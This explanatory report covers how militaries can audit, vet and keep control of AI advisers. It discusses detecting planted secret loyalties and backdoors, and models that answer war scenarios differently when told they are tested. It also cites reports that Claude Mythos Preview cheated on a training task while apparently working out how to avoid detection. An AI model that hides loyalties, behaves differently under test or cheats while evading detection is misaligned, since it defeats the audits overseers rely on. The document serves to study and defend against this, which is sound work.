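### How often auditors find a planted fault

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know the right answer, so they can count how often an auditor finds it. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors different amounts of information. Some knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. Others knew that it might have a secret loyalty, or even what kind of user would trigger it. These auditors used five techniques on each model, with 30 answers per technique, and found nothing. When the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the most successful technique worked in five of 30 attempts (17 percent).

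An auditor could test a model for loyalty to each principal on a list of suspects. Testing 50 principals in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even when the list is fairly short. A defence ministry might disagree, since Jensen and colleagues collected far more answers, though shorter ones, for their benchmark. The harder problem is that the auditor may not have thought to include the situation in which the loyalty shows.

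Auditors also need to test an untampered model for comparison. When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest tampered model showed the loyal behaviour in 40 percent of its audits, while the untampered version gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent. An auditor who tested only the untampered version could have wrongly accused its supplier.

Screening the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how worrying each of 100 random samples looked. When one sample in eight was planted, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three samples with the worst rating was planted. The counts are small, and about seven planted samples in the first batch probably got a milder rating, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilful attacker might use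 training data that looks innocent. A government that buys a finished model may also have no access to the data, and would then have to rely on the supplier to screen it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditors on a wider range of faults. They trained 56 models with 14 behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI investigator questioned each model in 16 separate runs and made ten guesses at the end of each. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of text. These averages cover all 14 behaviours, so they don't show how hard it was to find the preference for Russia.

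The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent with the hardest. Repeating an audit may help less than these averages suggest, because the investigator found some behaviours in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

One right guess in ten is a generous standard. A general can't withdraw an adviser based only on a list of ten suspicions, particularly when he doesn't know whether there is anything to find. But the investigator was a small model, and a better one might do more with the same tools. The researchers had also trained their models to deny the faults, which makes an audit harder. However, faults added through narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually, which would make an audit easier, so it is hard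 to say whether an audit of a real adviser would do better or worse.

### One sentence about testing

An audit or an acceptance test is useful only if the model behaves in service as it did in the test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford examined whether this holds for decisions to start a war, using 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model played the leader of a country considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

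The 32 scenarios covered every combination of five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times unchanged and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." added at the start. This produced 12,800 judgments in total.

Average willingness fell by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29 (95 percent confidence interval for the drop: 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models became less willing. The smallest drop was 5.41 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest was for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

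The reasons behind the scores changed too. The table shows how strongly each fact affected the answers, relative to the normal spread of a model's own scores. Chupilkin used this measure because the scores bunched together near zero once the sentence was included.

| Fact that changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
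| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims mattered most for 12 with it. The main change was that success and public support counted for less. Civilian victims counted for slightly more, but the rise from 0.81 to 0.88 is small enough to be chance, so a tester could be mistaken in concluding that the models had become more concerned about civilians.

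Chupilkin cautions that this doesn't show deception. The sentence mentions human values, and a model may reasonably have read that as an instruction to give them more weight. The experiment can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "human values." It also used only one very blunt sentence, and real testers would rarely announce themselves like that.

But they may not need to. Graves reports on an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview registered that they were in a test more often than they said so in their written answers. Mythos Preview once cheated on a training task while its internal activity suggested that it was working out how to avoid detection. Because the translation is partial, this is weaker evidence than a count of answers, but the written answers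 alone might have revealed nothing.

The effect Chupilkin found is large enough that it could change whether a ministry accepts an adviser. If a model had to average below 10 on such a scale, the typical model in his study would pass with the sentence and fail without it. Testers should therefore run the same questions with and without the sentence and report the difference. They should also vary the facts one at a time, because two models with the same average may reach it for different reasons.

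Test questions would be most informative if they looked like ordinary work. A headquarters could take 200 requests its officers made last month, change one fact in each, and submit them to the adviser in the usual format and at the usual time of day. Scenarios set in invented countries are easier to write, but they make it obvious that the crisis isn't real.

### Vetting software as if it were staff

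Armed forces already guard against people who might be working for someone else. They check an officer's background before giving him access to secrets, watch how he uses it, and check again every few years. In a memo, Pistillo and colleagues point out that an AI model in a headquarters fits the usual American definition of an insider risk, because it has authorised access and could do harm with it, wittingly or not. But most of the rules were written for "a person," so they may not cover software. The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour would lead to it losing access.

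Graves goes further and proposes an AI counterintelligence officer, a person employed by the agency rather than the supplier, who would check which documents a model had read, which reports it had helped to write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. Her strongest argument is the case of Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. He did damage by stealing secrets, and also through his position among the colleagues who interpreted them. An AI adviser that summarises reports has a similar position.

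Routine vetting did not expose the spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while living far beyond his salary, and investigators eventually caught him partly through his finances. Hanssen spied inside the FBI for over two decades, until a Russian source supplied evidence against him. Investigators could not examine an AI model's finances or catch it meeting a handler, but a defector might still reveal that his intelligence service had tampered with it.

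In other ways a model is much easier to investigate than a person. Investigators can make a thousand copies of a model and ask each one a different question, which nobody could have done with Philby. They can also examine its training data and some of its internal activity if the supplier lets them. Graves concludes that an agency that could inspect its model and chose not to would struggle to defend that choice afterwards.

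Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which overstates the likeness. An officer needs a second check because he may have changed since the first, for example by falling into debt. A model on a closed network stays the same until someone updates it, so checking it again makes sense when a new version arrives, when it gets access to new material, or when researchers discover a new kind of fault. But a supplier may issue several versions in a year, and a new version may make much of the old record worthless, whereas an officer's twenty years of good service still count for something after his promotion.

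A single model can also have a wider reach than Philby did, because it can serve every headquarters that buys it at the same time. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has over 1.3 million users, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They don't all use the same model, but a fault in any of the main ones could affect many of them at once. A second copy of the same model is a poor check because it would have the same fault. A different supplier's model is a better check, provided the same attacker hasn't reached it too. For this reason, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a separate source.

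The Foundation for American Innovation observes that the American bodies able to test models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for a model that favours China or its own developer, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. The companies also depend on the same government for contracts and export licences. The foundation would therefore give the job of testing to a body that answers to Congress.

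If vetting exposes a fault, the agency still has to work out what the model has already done. Graves notes that a company can repair its model but can't recall an intelligence estimate. In the case of the cargo ships, the headquarters would have about 90 morning summaries to reconsider. It could run the original reports through another model and list those that only the first one had left out, a check British intelligence couldn't run on Philby's advice. Officers would then have to decide which omissions had been reasonable, and which decisions they would have made differently had they known about the missile parts.

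## Rules and procedures for keeping control

A headquarters that finds a fault in its AI adviser can run old reports through a second model only if it kept the reports, recorded which version of the software processed them, and still has officers who can judge the results. The headquarters has to arrange all this before anything goes wrong.

Institutional control means that a command can do four things with its adviser, whoever is on duty:

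- see the basis of the advice, by tracing a recommendation to the reports, dates and assumptions behind it
- overrule the advice in time, while a different choice is still possible
- correct the system, and confirm that the correction has reached every copy in use
- work without the system, at a level of output the commander has accepted in advance

The institution has control only if whoever is on duty can keep the software in check. A sharp major who distrusts it may do so for two years and then move to another post, and his replacement must be able to do the same.

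A command can largely determine whether an officer is able to overrule the software's advice by timing the steps involved. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher will stay where it is for 20 minutes. An officer needs nine minutes to check the software's proposed strike and another 14 to arrange a different weapon. He has time to refuse the strike but not to replace it with a better one, so he can only partly overrule the advice.

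### One headquarters from purchase to withdrawal

A fictional corps headquarters wants software that ranks artillery targets and drafts an ammunition plan to match. Its contract requires that every recommendation list its source reports with their dates, that the corps be allowed to keep an older version running beside a new one, and that it be able to export its data in a format other software can read. These terms are much easier to get while several companies are competing for the sale than after one has won it.

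The licence also needs attention. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that commercial licences can restrict software to particular programs, users or environments. A corps that bought a licence for its home base might have no right to run the adviser in the field.

The corps next tests the software on targets from its own exercises, because the Pentagon's test manual for AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The software ranks the targets well, but it produces 240 recommendations a day, and tracing one to its sources takes nine minutes, so checking them all takes 36 hours. If an officer can do six hours of this work a day before losing concentration, the corps needs six reviewers. It has four, who can check only 160 recommendations. The commander can find two more officers, cap the output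 at 160, or let reviewers skip some sources. If the commander doesn't choose, reviewers will probably skip sources, because that needs no decision from anyone.

Authorisation involves two separate permissions. A security official has to allow the software onto the network, which Courtney says routinely takes three to six months or longer in the American services. Army software cleared for an office network needs another assessment before it can run on computers in the field. The commander gives the second permission, deciding what to use the advice for and setting conditions, such as a limit of 160 recommendations a day and no targets inside towns.

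In daily use, the conditions are met until the enemy attacks and the software makes 300 recommendations in a day. The commander keeps the cap on reviews, so his reviewers check the 160 that the software ranks highest, and nobody looks at the other 140. Once a week, the staff plans a day's artillery fire by hand. Twelve officers spend nine hours on work that would take them three with the adviser, so the drill adds 72 officer-hours of work a week.

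At the end of August the supplier delivers a new version that misreads an allied army's dates. The army writes the day before the month, so 09/04 on its reports means April 9, but the new version reads it as September 4. On September 6 the adviser recommends a strike on an ammunition depot outside a village, based on a report that appears to be two days old. The report is from April, and the depot has been a grain store since June. A reviewer opens the report, notices a mention of spring floods and stops the strike.

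The corps can see the fault but can't repair it, so it returns to the older version that evening, as the contract allows, while the supplier spends eight days on a fix. The staff uses the log to narrow its search for other mistakes. The software goes wrong only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month number, which is true of 132 dates a year. Of 1,100 recommendations since the update, 70 relied on reports with such dates, and the artillery has already fired on 11 of those targets. The staff examines these 11 first. Without the log, it would have to re-examine every target the artillery had struck that week.

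A year later the supplier discontinues the product. The staff know from the weekly drills that they can plan 60 targets a day by hand, and the commander has already decided which kinds of target to give up. The corps can therefore work without the adviser, though it does much less. A neighbouring corps that never held the drills has to find out during a battle how many targets its staff can plan by hand.

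### CSET's framework and five measures

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), recommends five measures for units that use such software, and the fictional corps adopted versions of several. The report starts with a three-part framework for judging how far to trust a system.

Scope concerns whether the system has a well-defined task and whether the present situation resembles its training data. A system trained in a desert may fail in a forest, and if a system will answer any question, users get no warning when they go beyond the tasks it does well. Data concerns whether the training material supports the system's conclusions. Information about combat is scarce, and deception and gaps in sensor coverage distort it. Human-machine interaction concerns the operator and the software as a single system, whose weaknesses include automation bias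 and leaders who allow too little time for judgment.

The first measure is to set deployment criteria. The commander specifies when, where and in what circumstances the unit may use the system, which guards against using it in conditions where it works badly, as it did in the Scarlet Dragon exercises when the weather shifted. But a commander may lose the tool when conditions change suddenly, which is often when he most wants it.

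Operator qualification addresses misplaced trust. CSET wants thorough training for all operators, and formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. The training has to be thorough because Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a half-day course could make misplaced trust worse. Turnover increases the amount of training needed. A headquarters that needs 30 qualified operators and loses a third of them to new postings each year has to train ten replacements a year.

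Certification goes out of date because the software, the staff and the enemy all change, so CSET recommends that units repeat it regularly. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 in Payne's war games, which is a reason to vary the test conditions. If certifying a unit took three days and a new model arrived every month, the unit would spend 36 days a year on certification. CSET also recommends sharing performance figures with data scientists as the unit works, and this might replace some of those days.

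A responsible AI officer would share information about the system, teach colleagues and report incidents to a higher authority. The post is meant to prevent confusion like that reported after Minab over who was supposed to catch outdated intelligence. Modelling it on existing military safety programmes is reasonable, but their existence isn't evidence that the approach works for software. A captain in this post may struggle to tell a general to stop using a tool. A staff as small as a division's plans cell would also find it hard to spare someone for the role.

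Finally, units should record flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, so that others can avoid them. A record helps only if it reaches the people who need it, and the analyst's note about the Minab school did not. Officers will also leave out their own mistakes if superiors use the records to punish them.

### Why the Pentagon's weapons directive mostly misses advisers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, displays that trained operators can readily understand, clear ways to switch functions off, and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

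A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones the operator has chosen. The directive's rules on testing and training apply to such a weapon, but it doesn't need the senior approvals.

The directive covers only weapon systems. If an army installs a target-ranking program in a rocket launcher, the program is part of a weapon, and the army has to test it under the directive. If the army installs the same program on a headquarters laptop, it is probably planning software, which the directive doesn't cover, although a wrong ranking could send a rocket to the same house. A lawyer could argue that the laptop is part of the weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of it. That argument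 is stronger for software that sends orders straight to the guns than for a chatbot that drafts plans.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair for most AI advisers but too strong for weapons, because the directive requires rigorous tests of any AI inside them.

The directive has other gaps. It doesn't cover cyber weapons. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive never defines an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior approvals for urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces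 a defence authorisation provision that sets notification requirements for waivers.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than rewritten from scratch. But a better definition of an autonomous weapon would not make the directive apply to software that only advises. To cover that software, the Pentagon would have to change the directive's scope.

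### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy covers AI advisers and mainly calls for speed. The strategy, a memorandum the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, includes decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" among its leading projects. The department's AI office must arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying models. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects that purchasing may come to depend more on how quickly a company updates its product.

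The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It is meant to remove obstacles that include some in testing and certification. The stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

There is a serious case for this. Suppose the current version of an adviser is wrong in 4 percent of its recommendations and the next version in 2 percent. A headquarters that handles 1,000 recommendations a month and waits five months for clearance will receive 100 more bad ones than if it had upgraded immediately. But this calculation assumes that the new version is better at this headquarters' work, which nobody knows until someone has tested it. Upgrades can also introduce errors, as one did with the fictional corps's date error.

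The strategy requires program managers to insist on modular designs with documented interfaces, which would help a command keep control because another company could connect to or replace a component without the main contractor's support. Another provision works against control by making exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review, which gives a commander a reason not to practise working without it.

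The 30-day target doesn't fit the existing clearance process, and Courtney thinks the board can only deal with delays case by case. He proposes three levels of certification. Office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence aids and logistics software that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service, and targeting software would go through full testing. This is sensible in principle, but the boundary between intelligence and targeting is hard to maintain. The known errors behind the Minab strike were in the intelligence, and a program that summarised intelligence records might get only the 15-day review.

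Courtney also warns that neither the test manual nor the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 makes deliberate attacks on a model a formal part of testing, so an adviser could pass its tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool. The act does require a policy on AI security that covers tampering and hostile instructions, and it creates a team to develop standards for performance, testing and ethical use. The board can't waive these duties because they are statutory, but the team's framework isn't due until June 2027, 17 months after the strategy.

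#### The June memorandum and a stricter rule for code

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains the order to update Directive 3000.09 and also covers AI outside weapons. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval, and to buy models from several suppliers. Commanders remain responsible for lawful use, and the memorandum describes the chain of command as consisting of "individuals," which excludes software.

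The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This covers correcting the system but only part of seeing what it does. A headquarters could meet the definition even if it learned only after a strike that the advice was wrong, because the definition doesn't require time to overrule the advice beforehand. Having several suppliers lets a command work without any one of them, but not without AI altogether. The White House also ordered a policy on governing AI across national security systems and standard methods for testing it. Neither is limited to weapons, so they could fill much of the gap in the rules.

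The Pentagon already has a stricter rule for code written by AI. Since September 8, 2026, its software teams have had to treat such code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. A similar rule for headquarters would treat a draft order as unverified until a named officer had checked it against its sources. It would be harder to follow, because a staff can't test a strike in a safe environment first, as programmers usually can with code.

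Congress could write such a rule into law through its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, but in mid-November it still had to negotiate and pass a final text (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House passed its own bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*). In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include safeguards.

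### Nuclear decisions

Governments have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement that didn't define control or provide for inspections. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because inspectors would need to see the software that each country hides most carefully. The statement still has some value, since a leader who handed the decision to a machine would be breaking a public commitment.

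The statement covers the decision but not the advice that leads to it. If warning software reports that missiles are on their way and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human will still decide, but the software may have largely determined his choice. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He would not have made the final decision, but his check mattered because it came before the warning reached the people who would.

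The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, as well as those critical to executing them. A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI banned agencies from using AI to remove that human. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which appears to include the ban. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that might.

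Congress has adopted a separate policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This protects the step after the decision but does much less for the step before it, when the president might consult an AI adviser.

### NATO, Britain and the European Union

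NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. They apply to AI in general, including advisers as well as weapons. Traceability helps people see what advice is based on, and governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles contain no figures or penalties, and each member state implements them itself.

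Britain has gone further in turning principles into duties. Its defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024, applies across the armed forces and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These posts are more senior than the ones CSET proposes for individual units, so the officers have more authority but are further from the day-to-day use of AI. Britain has also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI.

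The European Union's AI Act has detailed requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends on use, the act could apply to a corps's supply-planning software while it was lent to a civilian agency during a flood. The software might then need better records for that work than for military supply. Member states can still pass their own military rules, and the law of armed conflict applies in any case.

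### "A human makes the final decision"

Officials often describe their policy in these terms, as Admiral Cooper did in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Taken literally, the rule forbids software from carrying out a strike without a person's approval. It would rule out a system that counts down and then sends the fire order unless someone presses stop.

A rule that a person must make the final decision on every strike is useful because it prevents a faulty program from firing by itself and makes a particular person answerable for each one. But the rule doesn't require that person to have any minimum amount of time or information, so an officer who approves 50 targets with one click has complied with it.

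Requiring more people to approve a strike doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. In an example from IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the adviser for options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the adviser updates its estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance the target will escape. If the estimate is half what it should be, all three may approve a strike they would have rejected with the right figure.

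It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. A Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says that the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too heavily on AI without oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions." Both can be true if some AI-initiated actions don't count as critical. For example, choosing which building a drone looks at might not count because it isn't a strike, but it affects which buildings the commander hears about.

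Missile defence needs an exception, and Directive 3000.09 already treats it separately. Defensive weapons that fire at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision don't need the senior approvals, provided they don't select people as targets.

An inspector checking compliance could start with the approval log, which proves only that somebody clicked. The inspector would learn more from records of how long the officer had the recommendation open, which sources he read, how often he refused recommendations, and whether he had time to choose something else. Even these records can mislead, since an officer may leave a recommendation open while he answers the telephone.

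Planting errors is a more direct check. The four reviewers in the fictional corps handle about 4,800 recommendations a month. An inspector could add 60 flawed ones, or about one in 80, which would add nine hours of reviewing time. If the reviewers caught all 60, the commander could be 95 percent confident that they missed fewer than about 5 percent of errors of that kind. If only 20 were planted and the reviewers caught them all, they could still be missing as many as 14 percent. A second officer would have to hold the list of planted targets and withdraw any approved ones before the order reached a gun. The inspector should come from outside the headquarters, because a commander who wants more targets has a reason to plant easy errors.

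## Whether more capability means less control

An officer who checks recommendations against their sources takes longer than one who clicks "approve". Some people argue that a state at war can't accept that delay, because armed forces win by acting faster than the enemy and against more targets, and human review limits both. In their view, rivals won't tolerate that limit, so a state has to give up some control over its AI advisers or fall behind.

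Officials rarely put it so bluntly, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close in his January 2026 memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He called military AI a race, wrote that "speed wins," and told commanders to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables." He didn't propose removing human review, but an officer who follows the memo literally will look for steps to cut, and review is an obvious one.

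### How much time review takes

The belief that speed gives an advantage in combat is older than AI. The Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can act on the current situation while its opponent is still responding to the last one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that many people now expect AI to make this loop faster and better.

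An example with invented figures shows how much of that speed depends on dropping review. A headquarters takes eight hours to analyse a target, one hour to review the proposed strike and one hour to carry it out. An AI adviser then cuts the analysis to six minutes.

| Hours | By hand | AI adviser with review | AI adviser without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 0 |
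| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Total if execution takes 5 hours | 14 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The adviser makes the whole cycle nearly five times as fast with the review still in place. Dropping the review makes it another 1.9 times as fast, a large gain that is the best support for the argument. The example also shows why the pressure to drop the review grows as software improves. The review still takes an hour, but its share of the cycle has risen from 10 percent, when the staff worked by hand, to 48 percent, which makes it a more tempting cut for a commander who wants to save time.

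The gain shrinks when execution is slow. If crews need five hours to arm the aircraft and fly to the target, dropping the review makes the cycle only 1.2 times as fast. The commander could also have the review done while the aircraft are on their way, and call them back if the reviewer objects. The cycle would then take 5.1 hours, the same as with no review, though some flights would be wasted. This doesn't work for artillery shells, which can't be called back, and a reviewer may hesitate to recall a pilot who is ten minutes from the target.

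Review limits the number of strikes only when there are too few reviewers for the available weapons. If the headquarters has enough aircraft and bombs for 40 strikes a day, the reviews take 40 hours, which seven officers can manage at six hours each. Dropping the review wouldn't allow any more strikes. But an army launching 4,000 cheap drones a day would need about 670 reviewers, and few armies could spare that many. The argument from volume is therefore weak for expensive weapons and much stronger for cheap ones.

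### Which decisions are under the most pressure

Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a system act without human review, because a missile may land within minutes. Operators exercise control earlier, when they switch a system such as Patriot to automatic mode.

Attacks on mobile rocket launchers come next, because a launcher may drive away within minutes. An hour of review is usually too long, but software that shows the reviewer its sources and a recent image might cut the review to five minutes. In the example, the cycle would then take about 1.2 hours, compared with 1.1 hours with no review.

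Targets that can't move, such as bridges and barracks, leave time for review. An hour of review would take up less than 2 percent of the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes, and only about 8 percent if software cut that cycle to 12 hours. The school in Minab couldn't move either, so any rush to approve the strike came from the timetable for the opening assault. Plans for a whole campaign, or a decision to start a war, leave even more time for review. Leaders may still demand quick answers, even when the enemy isn't forcing a deadline.

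### When caution costs lives

Keeping review can also kill people. If a rocket launcher fires on a battalion every 20 minutes, an hour's review allows three more volleys.

Delay can endanger civilians too, because information goes out of date. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each hour that a family moves into an empty building on the target list. If people do the work by hand, the information is ten hours old when the bomb lands, so the chance that a family is inside is nearly 10 percent. With the AI adviser, the chance is about 2.1 percent if people review its work and about 1.1 percent if they don't.

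The review has to catch enough errors to make up for that extra percentage point. If the software picks the wrong building 2 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, the combined risk is about 2.5 percent with review and 3.1 percent without. If reviewers catch only 10 percent, the hour of review raises the risk to 3.9 percent, and the commander would do better to skip it. A careful reviewer who finishes by looking at a new image of the building would lower the risk further, because the image would also show whether someone had moved in.

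Most of the improvement in this example comes from the faster analysis. A state that refuses to use AI at all gives up that improvement, along with checks that a machine can do in seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, among the mistakes that large staffs and careful procedures failed to prevent. Software that compares every aiming point with a list of hospitals might stop some strikes like that one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the net effect of AI on civilian harm will depend largely on how well leaders implement it and how well people oversee it. The faster analysis and added checks are a strong case for using an AI adviser, but they don't justify accepting its proposals without review.

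### What Chinese and American officers write

Some Chinese officers want machines to take over decisions. Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, describes an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. Zhu, who heads the army's engineering university, wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Other scholars writing in the same journal are more cautious and want algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

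China's official line is that commanders decide. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper. The number that described a human commander as having final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects more writing about AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513. As a share of AI coverage, these articles rose only slightly, from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

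Lim counted phrases by keyword, and he points out that an official newspaper can show what the institution is committed to but not what its officers believe. He also thinks Xi Jinping distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for them, which would give China a reason to lean on AI that has little to do with the United States. Of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, five are gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience. If Lim is right, Xi is unlikely to change his mind whether the United States holds back on AI or moves quickly.

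Chinese military writers also see faults in fast systems. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of AI that alters facts to suit its users' biases. In October, two of the newspaper's writers credited Maven with cutting the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes in Iran, in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*. But they wrote that its accuracy drops noticeably under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and that its output may overload commanders and slow their decisions. Officers who believe this have a reason to invest in decoys and jammers as well as in a faster system of their own.

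Some of this criticism is propaganda. In March 2026, Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, criticised the United States for letting AI influence war decisions too much, in remarks carried by Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. China was pursuing similar technology at the time. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that Chinese experts study American advances and pursue similar capabilities while worrying that AI will intensify arms races and make escalation more likely.

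American writers describe the same pressure on their own forces. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that rivals' plans for AI-driven warfare push American forces to adopt AI faster, which can leave less patience for thorough evaluation. Each country can therefore use the other's enthusiasm to justify hurrying, even though its own officers write about the dangers.

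#### Whether the fear of delay is well founded

A state without AI advisers would have good reason to worry, because in the example it would take ten hours to do what its rival did in about two. A state that adopted AI and kept its review would be at most 1.9 times slower than a rival that dropped its review, and for many decisions the difference would be far smaller.

The United States also considers itself ahead. Hegseth's memo tells the military to "build on its lead," as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. He was defending export controls, so he had a reason to say they were working, and a lead in chips doesn't ensure a lead in what military headquarters can do with them. Still, a country that is ahead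 has more time to test its software than one trying to catch up.

The best reply is that nobody can tell exactly how far along a rival is. China's military programmes are secret, so a planner who assumes he has years to spare may be wrong. That is a good reason to prepare and practise faster procedures, but a weaker reason to use them before anyone knows whether the rival's unreviewed software hits the right targets.

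#### The 90-second scenario

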